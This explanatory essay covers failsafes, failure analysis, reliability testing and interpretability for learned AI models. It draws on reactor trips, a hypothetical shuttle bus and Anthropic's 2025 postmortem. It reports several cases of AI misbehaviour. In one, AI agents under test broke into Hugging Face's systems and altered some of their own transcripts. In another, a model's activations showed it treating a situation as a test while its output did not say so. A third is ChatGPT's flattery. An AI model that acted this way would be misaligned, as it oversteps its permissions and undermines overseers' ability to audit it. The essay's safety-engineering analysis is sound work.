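# Failure analysis, failsafes and formal verification for complex AI models

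## What is a failsafe, and what can go wrong with one?

A failsafe, such as a fire suppression system, is something that engineers add to a system to prevent or limit harm when another part of it fails. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses fire suppression to illustrate how designers deal with danger. They first try to remove whatever could burn or ignite, and where they can't, they install a suppression system. This creates a new danger, because the suppression system can itself fail. It may not go off during a fire, or it may go off when there is no fire and ruin the equipment beneath it. Most buildings are probably safer with such a system than without one, but that depends on how often it fails in each of these ways and how much harm each failure does.

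Engineers now put failsafes around learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules people wrote. To build one that recognises pedestrians, developers collect many labelled images, run them through a neural network (a long chain of simple arithmetic operations) and gradually adjust the network's parameters until its answers match the labels. Such networks often have millions of parameters, sometimes billions, and a person reading them will not find a rule for spotting pedestrians. Developers hope that a model that works on its training examples will also work on similar ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no strong method exists to guarantee this.

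Many learned models are right on nearly all ordinary inputs, but even these high-precision models ("precision" here means accuracy) can be undependable. Suppose a driverless shuttle bus has a camera that feeds a learned model ten images a second, and the model gets 99.9% of them right. In an hour it processes 36,000 images and gets 36 wrong. If those 36 are scattered through the hour, each mistake lasts a tenth of a second before the model gets the next image right. With the same accuracy, the 36 mistakes could instead come in a row, for example because the person ahead is in a wheelchair and the training images contained hardly any wheelchairs. The model would then miss that person for 3.6 seconds, in which time a bus moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres.

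An average also counts mistaking a person for a bin as no worse than mistaking a bin for a person. Dependability is a different standard. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define it as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. For dangerous systems, the acceptable failure rate can be very low. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of one failure in a million demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act.

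### Faults, errors, failures and hazards

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, and the shuttle bus can illustrate all three. A fault is the cause of an error, and in the bus it is the parameters that give wrong answers for wheelchair users. A fault can stay in the model for years without any effect, and Avižienis and colleagues call it dormant during that time. When a wheelchair user appears on the road, the fault produces an error, which is a wrong value inside the system. The bus's internal list of nearby objects leaves out the person. A failure occurs when the system's behaviour departs from what its designers specified or its users expect, so the bus fails when it doesn't brake. An error doesn't always lead to a failure, since the bus will still stop if a radar unit adds the missing object to the list in time.

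A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to an accident under the worst conditions in its surroundings. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adopts this definition from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. For the bus, one hazard is moving towards a person with too little road left to stop. This can happen even when nothing is broken, for example because the road is wetter than the designers assumed. Accidents in complex systems often happen because parts that each work as required interact in ways that nobody foresaw. The sociologist Charles Perrow called these normal accidents.

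Thinking about hazards also leads to remedies that don't involve the model. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle on an isolated track, where it would not need sophisticated AI to perceive its surroundings.

The definitions of these words vary between standards, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes. In the international standard that paper follows, the error comes first, as a person's mistake or a wrong state, and the fault is the form the error takes in the software. Dependability engineers such as Bloomfield and Rushby put the fault first, as in the bus example.

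### The main kinds of failsafe

A guard checks a system's inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs, and can block or override them. For example, if a learned model flies an unmanned aircraft, an ordinary navigation program can track the aircraft's position and take over when it leaves the permitted airspace. The fallback is what the system does after a guard acts. A self-driving bus might stop, pull over or hand control to a simpler program.

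A backup channel is a second system that can do the protective job by itself. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an example at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, where two systems can each shut down the reactor. One runs on about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that they contain no mistakes. The other is a much simpler hardwired system that uses no software.

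An interlock prevents a dangerous action until some condition holds. For example, it can keep a bus from moving while a door is open. Human approval requires a person to agree before the system acts, as when a doctor signs off a dose that a program has proposed.

Large plants use failsafes in layers. A nuclear power station usually has a control system for normal running, a limitation system that steps in to keep the plant within safe bounds while it keeps running, and a shutdown system. The safety guarantee rests on the shutdown system. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the limitation system is still worth having because it almost certainly reduces how often the plant needs an emergency shutdown, which is disruptive and expensive.

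### Missed trips and false trips

Reactor engineers call an automatic shutdown a trip. A failsafe can fail by not acting when it should, which is a missed trip, or by acting when it should not, which is a false trip. Littlewood and Rushby call these Type 1 and Type 2 failures, or failures of omission and commission.

*Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how one shutdown system works. Sensors measure quantities such as pressure, coolant flow and reactor power. An electronic unit compares each reading with a limit, called the set point, and sends a trip signal when the reading reaches it. If enough units send this signal, circuit breakers open and cut the current to the magnetic devices that hold the control rods. The released rods then shut the reactor down.

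If a reactor relies on a single sensor and that sensor sticks at a normal reading, the reactor won't trip when it should. Engineers can make this less likely by adding a second sensor and letting either one trip the reactor, but then one sensor stuck at a dangerous reading shuts down a plant that is working normally. The NRC manual works through these options and arrives at four channels, two of which must agree about the same quantity to trip the reactor. One broken channel can then neither cause a trip nor prevent one. Technicians can also take a channel out for testing and keep the same two-vote rule for the remaining three.

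Voting deals with broken sensors, but working sensors also have small errors, which make it hard to choose a set point. Suppose that damage begins when some quantity reaches 110, and that a sensor can be wrong by up to 5 in either direction. A set point of 105 catches every dangerous case, since a true value of 110 reads as at least 105. But a harmless 100 can also read as 105, so the reactor will sometimes shut down unnecessarily. A set point of 115 eliminates those false trips, but a true value of 119 may then read as 114 and go unnoticed. A stricter set point means fewer missed trips but more false ones. Engineers need better information about the true value to reduce both.

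Recalculating a failsafe's set point can sometimes reduce needless shutdowns. At Three Mile Island Unit 1, one set point limited the ratio of reactor power to coolant flow to 1.08. *Application of statistical combination of uncertainties* found that the usual way of allowing for uncertainty was more cautious than necessary. It combined the uncertainties statistically and concluded that the limit could rise to 1.1, which would make needless shutdowns less likely.

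False trips are common enough to matter. Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012), in *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, counted 383 trips at US reactors between January 2007 and July 2012 and examined 96 that a better design or process might have prevented. Of those 96, 16 started in the protection system itself, mostly during maintenance or testing. In five of the 16, part of the system was already tripped without anyone knowing, and a test of another channel completed the trip. A trip typically takes a reactor out of service for about two days.

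The shuttle bus also has a threshold. Its model scores how likely each object is to be a person, and the designers choose the score at which the bus brakes. If they set it very low, the bus will brake hard for plastic bags and throw standing passengers to the floor, but if they set it high, the bus will sometimes fail to brake for people.

### When there is somewhere safe to go

A failsafe puts a system into a safe state, a condition that its designers assume to be harmless. For a train, the obvious safe state is a halt. Bloomfield and Rushby count a failed train that comes to a halt as a safe failure, because the operator only loses some time and takes the train out of service. The reactor in the NRC manual reaches its safe state by default. It needs electric current to keep running, so a loss of power to the protection system causes a trip.

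The word "assume" matters in that definition because stopping is not always safe. A stopped bus is usually harmless, but not if it is on a level crossing. Bloomfield and Rushby note that even for reactors, a complete shutdown can be a complicated operation that needs expert operators as well as automatic equipment, and they point to the Fukushima accident.

An aircraft in flight cannot safely shut down, so Littlewood and Rushby recommend different arrangements for different systems. Two channels, either of which can shut everything down, suit a system with a safe state. For a system that has to keep running, they recommend a monitor that raises an alarm when the main channel misbehaves, so that the rest of the aircraft ignores that channel's output. Losing the output may also be dangerous, and another part of the aircraft has to compensate. In 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903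 treated the real motion of a stalling Airbus as implausible data and triggered an automatic reset, which temporarily blanked the pilots' instrument displays as they were trying to recover.

Choosing a failsafe is harder still for a program that gives medical advice, because the safe response depends on the patient's condition, which the program may have misjudged. Refusing to answer looks like the equivalent of stopping, and it may well be harmless when the question is about a mild rash. But it could delay treatment by hours for someone with chest pain at night. The program could send every doubtful case to hospital, but that also does harm if thousands of healthy people go.

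### Specifications and proofs

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For example, a specification for a bus might require the brakes to come on within a tenth of a second whenever the measured distance to the nearest object is shorter than the stopping distance. "The bus should be safe" is too vague to count as a specification because engineers can't check a system against it.

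They can check it by testing one case after another. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by machine, that a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers. Similarly, we can use school algebra to prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even without adding up every pair. A proof of the braking rule would cover all combinations of speed and distance, including those no tester would think to try.

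The proof would not cover a faulty distance sensor. The rule is about the *measured* distance, so a bus with a bad sensor can satisfy it and still hit someone. How much a proof covers is partly the engineers' choice. Littlewood and Rushby explain that engineers may verify only the abstract design, or the code that actually runs, and may extend the analysis to the sensors and the physical surroundings. A textbook chapter on their work, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, lists several ways a verified system can still be wrong. The proof software may be unsound, the engineers may have misunderstood what the system was for, or the specification may be inconsistent, mistaken or incomplete.

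Bloomfield and Rushby observe that learned models often have no specification. Nobody knows how to define a person in terms of pixel values, so the developers of the bus trained a model instead of writing rules.

How far to rely on a learned model with failsafes therefore depends on three questions. Why are the model's failures hard to analyse, even for people who can inspect every parameter? When does a failsafe add more risk than it removes, counting both how often things go wrong and how badly? When can an automated check, whether a simple guard or a full proof, replace a human one?

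## Why is it hard to find the cause when a complex model fails?

When a conventional machine fails, engineers usually trace the failure to a part and compare the part's behavior with its specification. They repair or replace the part, then show that the repair works and hasn't broken anything else. Suppose a reactor doesn't trip when its coolant flow drops. The engineers test the sensors, electronic units and breakers one at a time, and find a flow sensor that reads 100% whatever the flow. Its specification allows an error of 2%, so the sensor is at fault. They fit a new one and test it at several flow rates. The sensor affects the rest of the system only through its reading, so they don't have to examine the breakers again.

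All of this relies on people understanding how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that for very dangerous systems this understanding must be nearly complete, because testing alone can't show that failures are rare enough. They consider such understanding infeasible for learned models, whose developers arrive at the behaviour by experiment.

### Where the usual method breaks down

When the shuttle bus fails to detect a person in a wheelchair, an engineer can print out every number that the network computed for that image, but won't find a broken part, because every multiplication was correct. The wrong answer came from the combined effect of millions of parameters, most of which also help the network to recognise people on foot.

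Engineers also have no specification to check a network's individual parameters against, as they would for a flow sensor with an allowed error of 2%. Training sets all the parameters together, and many other combinations would work about as well.

Older systems produced intermediate results that people could check. In a self-driving car, one program might find the objects in an image, another track their movement, and another decide when to brake. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators could see from such records that its software had kept changing its classification of her. Some developers now train a single network end to end, to turn camera images directly into steering and braking commands. This can improve performance, since training adjusts the whole network towards the final result, but the network may never produce a list of objects. If the car doesn't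 brake for a pedestrian, investigators can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it failed to detect the person or wrongly predicted that they would stay on the pavement, and these mistakes need different repairs.

Repair is also difficult. The developers of the bus could add 5,000 pictures of wheelchair users and train the network again, but this would change parameters that the network also uses for everything else. The bus might start braking for shopping trolleys or get worse at recognising cyclists. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives a real example. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT began to flatter people extravagantly and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the new version before releasing it, but the problem became apparent only when users reported it. Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of neural networks, has an interest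 in saying that testing a model's behaviour isn't enough, but in this case it clearly wasn't.

### Looking for hazards in advance

Engineers also try to predict failures. In one common method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part can fail and what each failure would do to the system. A pump, for example, can stop, leak or run too fast. Nobody can make such a list for the parameters of a neural network, but analysts can treat the whole network as one part. The bus's network can miss a person, report a person who isn't there or misjudge where a person is. That list helps engineers choose guards, but it doesn't explain why the network would make these mistakes.

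A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, looks for deviations from the intended flows in a plant, but the inside of a neural network has no intended flow to compare against. In a HAZOP, a team goes through the plant's drawings and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow. For "no flow" in a cooling pipe, the team asks what could block the pipe and what would then overheat. Guide words can also be useful for a model's inputs and outputs, where "no image" might mean a dead camera and "late detection" a slow processor.

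Nancy Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to prevent. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) describes four steps. Analysts first define the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each process, and what feedback each controller receives. Next, they look for control actions that could be unsafe, and finally they work out how each could happen.

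Braking is one of the bus's control actions. The analysts ask whether it would be dangerous to brake, not to brake, to brake too early or too late, or to brake too much or too little. Not braking for a pedestrian is dangerous, but so is braking sharply with a lorry close behind. An analyst can find both hazards without examining the network's internals, and both can occur when every part is working. Jatho and colleagues cite the Mars Polar Lander and the first Ariane 5 rocket as accidents in which the control of the system went wrong without a chain of broken components.

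Jatho and colleagues then tried STPA on two uses of machine learning. One was a score that rates a patient's risk of misusing certain drugs, which US doctors and pharmacists see when they prescribe or dispense them. At least 27 of the 51 state-level programmes (counting the District of Columbia) used such scores. Officials had adopted them largely to reduce opioid addiction and overdose deaths, but the analysis showed that the score's developers had optimised it to reduce the illegal distribution or abuse of prescription drugs. Jatho and colleagues concluded that the system could even increase deaths, for example if a patient who lost a prescription bought something more dangerous on the street. Making the model more accurate wouldn't remove this hazard, because the score would still be optimised for the wrong goal.

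The other case was face recognition in criminal justice. Bloomfield and Rushby report that both analyses found previously unrecognised hazards. These are good reasons to use STPA, but the evidence has limits. The researchers had no access to either system's data or to the versions in official use, and worked from manuals, patents and other public documents. They therefore identified a plausible way for the drug score to cause deaths, but didn't measure whether it had. They also say that STPA depends on the team's expertise much more than conventional safety analysis does. Their team for the drug score had five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert.

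STPA can show that a missed braking command would be dangerous, but it doesn't normally explain why a network would miss one. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) tried to extend it to do so. Their version, DeepSTPA, also covers data collection and model training, and it breaks the network down by layer to look for root causes. They demonstrated it on an automatic emergency braking system. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) offers a guideline for applying STPA to AI, developed on three systems, including one that gives insulin injections. But according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), people who build products with machine learning seldom try to anticipate hazards.

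### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem to three faults in the conventional software that runs the model. They took weeks to sort out, even though such faults should be easier to deal with than a fault in the model's learned parameters.

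A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The network calculates a probability for each possible next token, and ordinary software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Other software assigns each request to a server.

The first fault was in this routing. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the fault more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Users who reached the wrong server were likely to reach it again with their next message, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

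On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a second fault, a misconfiguration that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. The answer to an English question could contain a Thai word, and code could contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault had a longer history. Claude is too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread across many chips, which must all arrive at the same most likely token. Some of the calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, which hold more digits. Probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4009 round to the same value at 16 bits but remain different at 32 bits. The calculations could give different results for the most likely token, and that token would sometimes drop out altogether. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

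On 26 August 2025, its engineers deployed new code that dealt with the rounding. They believed they had fixed the root cause, so they removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together.

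This bug was hard to pin down because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug's behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Meanwhile, the other two faults were producing different symptoms, on different platforms and at different rates, so the three faults together looked like random deterioration with no single cause. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's change in load balancing, which seemed routine.

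Anthropic tested Claude throughout, but its tests didn't detect the problems users were noticing. This was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray token might not change the final answer. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. If a test score normally varies by two points between runs, a fault that lowers it by one point won't be noticeable.

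The best evidence was in users' conversations, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read these, particularly if the user hasn't submitted them as feedback. These rules protect users, but they also kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. Reports from users helped greatly in isolating the bugs.

Anthropic reversed the second fault on 2 September and corrected the routing code on 4 September. It undid the third change for Claude Haiku 3.5, where it had first seen the bug, on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. The engineers could not reproduce this bug on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared. The company has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from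 broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

The usual method eventually worked because the faulty part had something like a specification. The program was supposed to find the most likely tokens, and the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. If training had instead left Claude's parameters with a tendency to write bad code, the engineers would have had no correct version to compare them with.

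### Do models fail consistently or at random?

Whether a search for the cause is likely to succeed depends partly on whether a model makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose a person weighs 70 kilograms. A scale that reads 72 every time has a squared error of 4, all from bias. A scale that reads 68 half the time and 72 the other half has the same squared error, but its average is right, so all of its error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second.

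The researchers gave each model the same task at least 30 times. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and real programming problems. For the programming problems, the researchers recorded which automatic checks the model's code passed each time.

The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Models reason for longer about hard questions, so difficulty alone might have explained this. The researchers therefore also split the answers to each question at the median length of reasoning and compared the two halves. Variance accounted for a substantially larger share of the errors in the longer half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

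Larger models weren't always more consistent. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy questions became more systematic. On the hardest questions, the share of errors due to variance stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors overall.

Averaging several answers reduced variance but not bias. The researchers used 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question, formed groups of up to 32, and averaged the probabilities within each group. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, so averaging 32 answers left about a thirty-second of it. A model that acts in the world often can't use this method, because actions such as deleting a file can't be averaged.

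Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced models fail at complex tasks, they will tend to fail inconsistently, more like an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments support only part of this prediction. All the main tasks had known right answers, and the researchers expect systematic error to dominate where developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective, as with the drug-misuse score. The models tested date from 2025, and much more capable ones now exist.

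Critics soon raised other objections. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper mixes its technical definition of incoherence with the ordinary meaning of the word. The difference matters because a model that is wrong once in a thousand tries can have a higher error-incoherence than one that is wrong half the time. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that at least three different problems lie behind it, each with its own cause and remedy. This objection matters most for failure analysis, because an engineer can't find out why a model's answers vary just by measuring how much they do.

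A systematic failure is easier to investigate, and one repair may prevent many accidents. A bus that fails to detect one wheelchair user will probably fail to detect the next, so engineers can reproduce the failure, compare it with cases the model gets right, and look for gaps in the training data or a badly chosen objective.

After an incoherent failure, the model may well get the right answer when an engineer runs it again. The engineer then has to compare failure rates, which takes a lot of data. If a model fails 4% of the time and a proposed repair cuts this to 2%, it would take roughly a thousand runs of each version to be reasonably confident that the repair helped. But failures that look random can still have a definite cause. Anthropic's third bug, which made Claude's answers vary from one request to the next, came from one faulty operation.

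### Rerunning and probing a model

In some ways, a model is easier to investigate than a person or an aircraft. Nobody can fly a crashed aircraft into the same storm again, and a driver may misremember an accident. Developers who have kept the model, its input and the random numbers it used can often rerun the failure exactly. They can also change one thing at a time. For the bus, they might replace the wheelchair with a pushchair, or move the same person into better light, and learn within an afternoon what the mistake depends on. They can even record every number inside the network and alter some of them to see whether the answer changes, which no investigator can do with a human driver's brain.

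These are large advantages, and they can help investigators identify a cause well enough to act on it. If the bus fails only when a wheelchair is in shadow, the operator can keep it off certain streets until the developers have a better model. But investigators don't always have the access to the model and the reliable records they need. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs.) *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. The agents had also looked for ways to alter their transcripts. The evaluation group METR found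 small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

### How far interpretability helps

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network mean. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these work together. The team now gives priority to work that can improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This includes finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, such as attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

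Investigators can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This makes it more important to read the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text.

One promising tool translates activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a model together, one to turn a set of activations into a written description and the other to try to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must have carried much of the same information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before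 its release, the tool found cases where the activations indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although its written output never mentioned this.

Training rewards these descriptions for helping to rebuild the numbers, not directly for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. They also had AI agents investigate a model that had been deliberately made to misbehave. Agents with the tool did better at finding the problem than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This is close to what a failure investigator needs, but the researchers had planted the problem and could check the agents' answers, which nobody can do after a real failure. Lindsey says that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

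Some researchers think that networks are much easier to understand than this suggests. In older work on an image model, one neuron (one of the small units that make up a network) responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, which many researchers took as evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas together arbitrarily. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a Goodfire essay from October 2026, Cammarata says he thinks the neuron was instead responding to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that model's last layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the network's design, up from almost none. He also says that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

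Other researchers are doubtful. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Even if Cammarata is right about individual neurons, that may not help much after an accident. An engineer who knew what every neuron in the bus's network responds to would still have to work out how millions of them together led it to miss the wheelchair, and which ones to change without disrupting the rest of the network.

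## Why can testing not show that a very accurate model is safe?

Engineers who can't explain how a model works can still run it many times and count its failures. A few hundred tests will show whether a model fails about 5% of the time. Systems whose failures are dangerous have to fail far less often than that, and confirming a lower failure rate takes more tests.

Suppose a model fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers usually look for the failure rate that would give the model only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

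(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05. The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in a thousand times. To claim that it fails less than once in a million times, they need three million tests without a failure. If one of n tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the one-in-a-million claim takes about 4.7 million tests.

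Here, "95% confidence" means that a model worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. The probability that the model is good enough also depends on what engineers knew about it before testing, so it need not be 95%.

For passenger aircraft, regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the 100 million to a billion flights that an aircraft type makes in its lifetime. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into about one such failure in a billion hours. Flying a billion test hours would take one aircraft about 115,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 more than a century. Even if those hours passed without a failure, the chance of another billion without one would be only about 50% if engineers knew nothing else about the aircraft.

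The target for self-driving cars may be as strict as the one for aircraft, or stricter. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so cars ten times safer would have about one. But Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even this would not satisfy the public. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he said that 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the cars may need to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

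### The failures that remain

Accuracy also makes failures harder to study. To collect 100 failures, developers need about 10,000 cases if the model is 99% accurate, but a million if it is 99.99% accurate, and someone has to work out the right answer for each case. Repairs are harder to check too, because confirming that a repair has halved a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes nearly half a million runs of each version.

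The remaining failures tend to involve unusual inputs, because a model learns common situations from many examples and developers find the common mistakes first. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of situation that the shuttle bus can't handle, and it meets each kind about once in ten million miles. Ten million miles of testing will reveal about 630 of them. If the developers fix all 630, the bus will still meet a situation it can't handle about every 27,000 miles, compared with every 10,000 miles before.

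These situations can be ordinary for people. Henry Liu, an engineer quoted in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), estimates that about 95% of the situations in which self-driving cars crash or hand over control are routine for a human driver. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many robotaxis run by Alphabet's Waymo stopped and blocked intersections.

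The 3/n rule holds only if the tests are a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the system. If developers test the bus mostly on dry weekdays, they learn little about wet Saturday nights, even from a million tests without a failure. Adding extra wheelchairs and snowstorms helps find faults, but the results no longer give the failure rate in ordinary service. The tests must also be independent, and the 36,000 images from an hour's drive are not, because each one looks much like the last. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that successive miles of driving are independent.

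It can even be hard to tell whether a test was a failure. If a guard makes the bus brake and no accident follows, the guard may have prevented one or may have braked for no reason. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain that assessors have to reconstruct, often by simulation, what would have happened without the braking. They also studied records that show when a guard failed but not whether the failure was a missed trip or a false trip. Assessors who tried to make cautious allowances for the missing detail could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

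### Starting with some confidence in the design

Aircraft makers examine an aircraft's design and construction as well as testing it. This examination gives them some confidence that the aircraft has few faults or none. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who are 95% confident that a system has no faults. If it then runs for n hours without failing, they can expect about another 10n hours without a failure.

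This calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor states how likely every possible failure rate is and updates these probabilities using test results. Few people can justify so much detail, and when failures are rare, the details they make up can determine the answer. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. The calculation then uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with this belief.

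*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. Strigini (2021) notes that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving.

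Suppose that an assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the other 10% is the probability that the car is only slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because a very dangerous car would soon cause a death. The slightly more dangerous car would have about a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death. Driving that far without a death therefore cuts the assessor's doubt from 10% to about 5%, so the assessor needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million. If one person died along the way, the assessor who began with 90% confidence would need about 1.6 billion miles by the same formula.

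The method works only if the assessor's initial confidence is justified. For conventional software, an assessor can base that confidence on how often similar systems that passed the same checks turned out to have dangerous faults. Nobody understands the design of a learned model well enough to justify such confidence. A model that gets one image in a thousand wrong certainly has faults, so an assessor can't start out 95% confident that it has none. Starting out confident that its dangerous failures are very rare would assume what the testing was supposed to establish. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the confidence on a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods, including proof.

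Even a small doubt about the design can dominate the estimate of risk. Strigini (2025) imagines 90% confidence that a system fails once in ten million missions, and a 10% chance that it really fails once in a hundred. The overall probability of failure is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or about one in a thousand. Almost all of this comes from the 10% doubt, so an even better figure for the intended design would hardly change it. Such doubts are reasonable. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where assessments made before operation were badly wrong.

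### Expanding in stages

Safe operation can reduce this doubt, and operators can limit the harm by starting small. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this approach, called bootstrapping, could work for an aircraft. Before the first passenger flight, the maker needs only enough evidence for perhaps six months of operation with a few aircraft, rather than for the type's whole life. Six months without a failure then count as evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

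In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, prior confidence gives a tenfold gain, so 10,000 hours of testing are enough to support a first year of service that might amount to 100,000 hours. If the gain stayed the same, that first year would support a million hours, and three more steps would reach a billion. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out the mathematics of such a staged expansion.

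Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who works on self-driving car safety, objects to bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience. He accepts it when engineers have good reasons for confidence before they start. He points out that early users take a greater risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this ethical because the estimated risk is acceptable from the first day and falls with experience.

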